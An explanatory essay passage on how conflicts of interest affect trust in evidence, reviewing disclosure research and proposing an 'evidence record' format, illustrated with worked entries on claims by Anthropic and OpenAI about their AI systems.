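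A warning may also fail because people find it hard to ignore a number they have already seen. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students saw a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low before answering questions such as how many people live in the United States. Some also read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up, and others read different warnings. The figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Someone who reads that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research may similarly keep their own estimate close to 26%, even after learning who measured it.

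In conversation, disclosing a conflict of interest can pressure people to accept advice. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments in which disclosure lowered people's trust in advice but also made some of them worry that rejecting it would look like an accusation. Someone reading a report alone doesn't face this pressure, but a journalist interviewing an executive may.

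### Doctors who marked down good trials

Readers can also discount evidence too heavily or in the wrong place. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of fictional trials of three fictional drugs to 503 American doctors, 269 of whom responded. The trials had high, medium or low rigour. Each summary named either a drug company or a public body, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), as the funder, or did not mention funding.

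The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones. But their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). This gap was similar at every level of rigour.

The Cochrane reviewers found that standard quality checks did not explain sponsors' better results, so discounting even the most rigorous sponsored trials is not necessarily a mistake. The doctors' judgment of the methods is harder to defend. They rated the same methods as less rigorous when the summary named a company as the funder than when it left out the funding (odds ratio 0.63), and they were also less confident in the results. A doctor who lowers the rating for rigour because of the sponsor, and then lowers confidence again for the same reason, has counted the sponsor's stake twice.

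In their ordinary work, readers may not discount evidence for a conflict of interest at all. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. A random half of the reviewers received the authors' disclosures. Their scores averaged 2.74 out of 5, against 2.70 for the other reviewers. When authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who knew about it gave slightly higher scores than those who didn't (2.96 against 2.85), though the difference could have been chance.

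These reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them. But when John and colleagues asked them what scores they would have given if they had been in the other group, their answers were almost the same as their real scores.

Kesselheim's result may have been different because the funding was more noticeable in his study. His doctors read several summaries with different funders and knew they were in a study, while a reviewer normally assesses one paper. John and colleagues mention an earlier study that showed each person only one summary and also found no effect. How much readers discount a result may therefore depend on how prominently the funding appears, which is unrelated to how much the funding biased the result.

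### What existing formats keep together

Several existing formats record ties, evidence or both. They differ in how closely they connect a tie to the claim it might have affected.

Thousands of medical journals use the disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In the version that John and colleagues used, authors listed any support for the manuscript and any relationships from the previous 36 months that might seem to have influenced it. A reader who learns from the form that an author owns shares in a company must still work out which of the paper's conclusions would benefit that company.

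Reviewers of medical trials can use Cochrane's Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT) to collect information about a trial's funding and its investigators' ties, and to decide whether these give cause for notable concern. They then use that judgement when they assess how the trial's design, its results or any missing results might be biased.

Intelligence analysts in NATO countries use the Admiralty code, which grades the source and the information separately. The source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the information gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean the analyst cannot judge. A report graded E2 comes from an unreliable source but is probably true. This separation would have helped Kesselheim's doctors. However, one letter per source is too crude for an AI company, whose technical documents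 may deserve more trust than its chief executive's interviews. The code also doesn't record what a source stands to gain.

The Evaluation Cards of Reuel, Chim and colleagues label each test result to show whether the developer, a third party or both together produced the score. The cards also link each score to the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule, so that readers don't confuse two results with similar names. But the "third party" label covers both an evaluator funded by donations and one whose main customer is the developer.

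*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) introduced GUIDE-LLM, a list of questions for researchers who use AI models. Item G.1 covers more kinds of ties than most disclosure forms do. Under item G.1, researchers should disclose funding, free computing or access to models, past and present jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in the technology. They should disclose these ties whether or not they think the ties affected the research.

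The answers vary in detail. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, explain that one of them works for a bank, that a Swiss public grant paid about $70 for access to the models, and that no AI company gave support. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) states "No funding or collaboration with LLM developers". That leaves open whether the researchers own shares or have relatives in the industry, although they may have had no such interests to declare.

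RAND, an American research organisation, published a disclosure that links conflicts of interest to particular conclusions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways to protect AI systems, drawing on the views of more than 20 experts. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. According to the disclosure, several recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market, including red-teaming (simulated attack) specifications and audit protocols. Readers can look these up in the rankings, where the red-teaming specifications came second for cost-effectiveness and the audit protocols seventh for importance. Readers also learn that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews behind the rankings.

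Even this disclosure has gaps. It covers Irregular and a start-up called Watertight AI, but not Palo Alto Networks, which employs another author and also sells security products. RAND gave the disclosure to its peer reviewers, citing research that this makes them scrutinise a paper more closely. That claim is hard to reconcile with John and colleagues' trial. RAND also asked the reviewers whether the method could have favoured the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Specific questions like these may work better than disclosure alone.

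A developer can also disclose an interest and give readers a way to check the work. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) evaluates a writing toolkit whose founder is one of the paper's authors. The authors acknowledge their interest and publish what others need to rerun the toolkit's automatic checks. They leave a blinded evaluation of its output to a separate study, so readers know which part of the paper they still have to take on trust.

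| Format | What does it attach the tie to? | Does it give the direction of the stake? | Does it include the quality of the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE form | A whole paper | No | No |
| TACIT | A trial and its results | Partly | Yes |
| Admiralty code | Nothing, since it records no ties | No | Yes, separately from the source |
| Evaluation Cards | A single score | No | Partly, by flagging missing settings |
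| GUIDE-LLM, item G.1 | A whole study | No | Only through other items |
| RAND's disclosure | Particular recommendations | Yes | No, the reviewers judge it |

None of these formats leads to a change in belief, because their designers had other purposes. An evidence record can combine their best features and add a final step for revising beliefs.

### An evidence record, field by field

An evidence record is a written log of each piece of evidence, the interests behind it, and the change in belief it caused. A spreadsheet or notebook is enough.

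| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that could turn out to be false |
| Date | When the party made the claim, and when to review the entry |
| Kind of material | Argument, checkable object, measurement, testimony or forecast |
| Who produced it, paid for it and published it | All three, even if they are the same organisation |
| Direction of each stake | What each party gains if people believe the claim, and what it gains if they don't |
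| If the claim were false | What the party would probably have said instead |
| What is missing | Any results, settings or failures that you would expect to see |
| Outside checks and their ties | Who checked which part, and what they need from the party |
| Likelihood ratio, with a range | One figure before considering the stakes and one after |
| Belief before and after | Two percentages |
| Your own stake | Shares, job, friends and anything you have said in public |
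| What would reverse the entry | A result that might realistically appear |

Each entry should record one narrow claim. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement needs separate entries for whether the proof is valid and whether the model worked independently, because outsiders can check the first much better than the second. Repeated reports of one press release belong in a single entry.

The most important field records what the party would have said if the claim were false. If a company would have made the same announcement, the entry should not change anyone's view of the claim.

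Readers should judge the quality of the evidence before they fill in the stakes:

1. Read the method, code or reasoning. If possible, ask a colleague to remove the names first.
2. Work out the likelihood ratio as if a disinterested group had produced the evidence.
3. Fill in the stakes. Lower the ratio only where you have to take the party's word for something.
4. Write down the new ratio, and leave the first one as it was.

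Assessing the evidence before considering who has an interest in it matters because the doctors in Kesselheim's study judged methods differently when they knew the funder. This order may also reduce a reader's own bias. In the road accident experiment, people who read the papers before learning which side they were on gave less one-sided guesses. Removing names will often be impractical, because everyone knows who announced a famous result, but a reader can still write down the first ratio before thinking about the stakes.

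The range should reflect doubts about both the evidence and the discount. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), illustrates doubt about the evidence with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score is about 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, so that readers can decide whether they need another test. Statistical intervals don't account for conflicts of interest, so the recorded range should usually be wider.

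### Three entries

The entries below belong to an imaginary science journalist. Her pension fund holds shares in Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and she once wrote that AI was nowhere near doing original mathematics. The probabilities are judgements, and another careful reader might choose different ones.

| Field | Anthropic's automation index | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Flaws found by Claude Mythos |
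|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research | OpenAI has a valid proof that a fluid can blow up under a smooth outside force | Mythos found at least 1,000 real and previously unknown security flaws |
| Date and review | September 2026; review when the next figures appear | September 2026; review when experts have read the paper | April 2026; review as software makers publish repairs |
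| Kind of material | Measurement | Checkable object | Measurement, mostly on Anthropic's word |
| Produced, paid for and published by | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Direction of stakes | Anthropic: up, to impress investors; down, to avoid regulation | OpenAI: valid. Its rivals: invalid | Anthropic: up, for attention and sales. Its rivals: down |
| If the claim were false | Possibly a similar figure from a kinder rating | The code would fail, or would prove something else | Possibly "thousands" anyway, counting false alarms |
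| What is missing | Ratings by another company's model | A full expert check of the written paper | The false-positive rate |
| Outside checks and their ties | None of the index itself | Anyone can run the code, including rivals | Experts hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports |
| Ratio before stakes | 10 | 100 | 6 |
| Ratio after stakes | 3.3 (2 to 10) | 100 (30 to 300) | 3 (1.5 to 6) |
| Belief before and after | 30% to 59% (46% to 81%) | 20% to 96% (88% to 99%) | 30% to 56% (39% to 72%) |
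| Own stake | Her fund gains if it is true | She would have to admit she was wrong | Her fund gains if it is true |
| What would reverse it | Independent raters put the share below 10% | The formal statement turns out not to match the official problem | Software makers reject most of the reports |

The discount for the company's stake differs greatly between the entries. It cuts the ratio for the index to a third, because Anthropic chose the tasks and its own model rated them, but leaves the ratio for the proof unchanged, because OpenAI's wish to be right doesn't affect whether the code passes. The journalist's remaining doubt is mostly whether the proof's formal statement means what it should, and she would have the same doubt if a university had published the proof.

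Her belief about the proof starts at 20%, her estimate after the headline but before anyone had examined the code. Her own stake inclines her to disbelieve in this case and to believe in the other two. She could correct for this without a formula by asking someone who never doubted AI mathematics to look at her figures.

### Revising an entry when a check arrives

Later, Mozilla reported its 271 repairs to Firefox. The journalist starts from her latest belief, 56%, which is odds of about 1.29 to 1. She again judges the evidence first. She estimates a 40% chance that the maker of a major browser would report hundreds of repairs if Mythos had found at least 1,000 real flaws, and an 8% chance if it had not, since the flaws might be concentrated in one program. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 5.

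She then considers Mozilla's ties. It might have counted generously because it was working with Anthropic, but competitors can inspect its repairs. She therefore raises the 8% only to 10%, which lowers the ratio to 4:

1.29 × 4 = 5.16, or a belief of about 84%

If the new ratio is between 2 and 8, the lowest combination of figures gives 56% and the highest gives 95%. These limits are wide because each is reached only if she made both errors in the same direction.

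She dates the revision and adds it below the original entry, because if she replaced 56% with 84%, she might later remember having been confident from the start. She also leaves the false-positive rate on the list of missing items, because Mozilla reported the flaws it had fixed but not how many useless reports it had read.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests would have justified a much smaller change. They were more independent than Mozilla's report, but they measured how well Mythos could attack simulated networks. A model that does this well is somewhat more likely to be good at finding flaws, so the tests are slightly relevant to the claim about 1,000 flaws. They belong mainly in a separate entry about hacking ability, where they should get a high ratio.

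For the same reason, METR's report from November should change the entry for the automation index only slightly. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but the claim is about the share of research that Claude led.

### How a record can go wrong

The journalist could mistakenly count Anthropic's stake twice. She has already cut the ratio for the index from 10 to 3.3 because of it. If she remembers the share sale and divides by three again, the ratio falls to 1.1 and her belief ends at 32% instead of 59%. She could make the same mistake by starting from a low prior because "companies always exaggerate" and then discounting the evidence as well. Writing down both ratios makes the first error easy to find. To avoid the second, she should base the prior on how plausible the claim was before the company spoke.

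A record full of percentages can make guesses look like measurements. The 59% for the index comes from a ratio that could reasonably be anywhere from 2 to 10. If the journalist would publish a story at 60% but not at 50%, she should not let the difference between 59% and 61% decide. She should redo the calculation with 2 and with 10, and look for more evidence if the results lead to different decisions.

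A reader can easily record conflicts of interest only for people she disagrees with. If she distrusts AI companies, she may fill in the stakes for Anthropic but leave that field blank for a critic with a book to sell, while an enthusiast may do the opposite. To check for this, she can sort the entries by whether she welcomed the claim and compare the average number of stakes per entry in each group. An average of three for unwelcome claims and one for welcome claims could reflect a real difference, but it is a good reason to look again. She should leave the field blank only if she looked and found nothing, and write "not checked" if she hasn't looked.

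METR's finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down was good evidence about the tools of early 2025 but a poor guide to the tools available a year later. An entry about an AI model should name the version and have a review date. Stakes also change. For example, some Anthropic employees' stakes may shrink after about the middle of May 2027, when the limits on selling their shares end. Anything they said before then should still be recorded with the stake they had when they said it.

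Few people would fill in twelve fields for every news story. Reuel and colleagues designed their cards to be useful even when many fields are empty, partly because researchers have not widely adopted forms they had to fill in by hand. A reader in a hurry could write only the claim, the direction of the stakes, what the party would have said if the claim were false, and their own belief before and after. The full version makes sense for claims that might change a vote, an investment, a job or a published article.

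### What nobody has tested

Nobody seems to have tested whether keeping a record like this makes people's beliefs about AI more accurate. Some evidence supports parts of the practice. Students who listed the weaknesses in their own side's case predicted a judge's award with less bias, and players who learned the true number after every round became better at interpreting silence. But those were short exercises with clear answers. A reader who keeps a record about AI may wait years to learn whether she was right, and some claims will never have a clear answer.

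The record could even do harm. Someone who has written down a company's stake may feel that she has dealt with it and rely on the claim too much, like the reviewers who thought they could correct for conflicts. Advisers in the coin-jar experiment also exaggerated more after a disclosure, and developers might do the same if they expected many readers to keep such records and discount their claims.

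Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving several hundred people the same 30 claims by AI companies and their critics, all of which would turn out true or false within a year. One randomly chosen group would use the full record, another would write down only its beliefs before and after reading the evidence, and a third would read the evidence with an ordinary disclosure. The researchers could then compare each group's final beliefs with what happened. The claims would need to include some made against a party's interest as well as flattering ones, because a group that simply distrusted everybody would look accurate if most of the claims were false.
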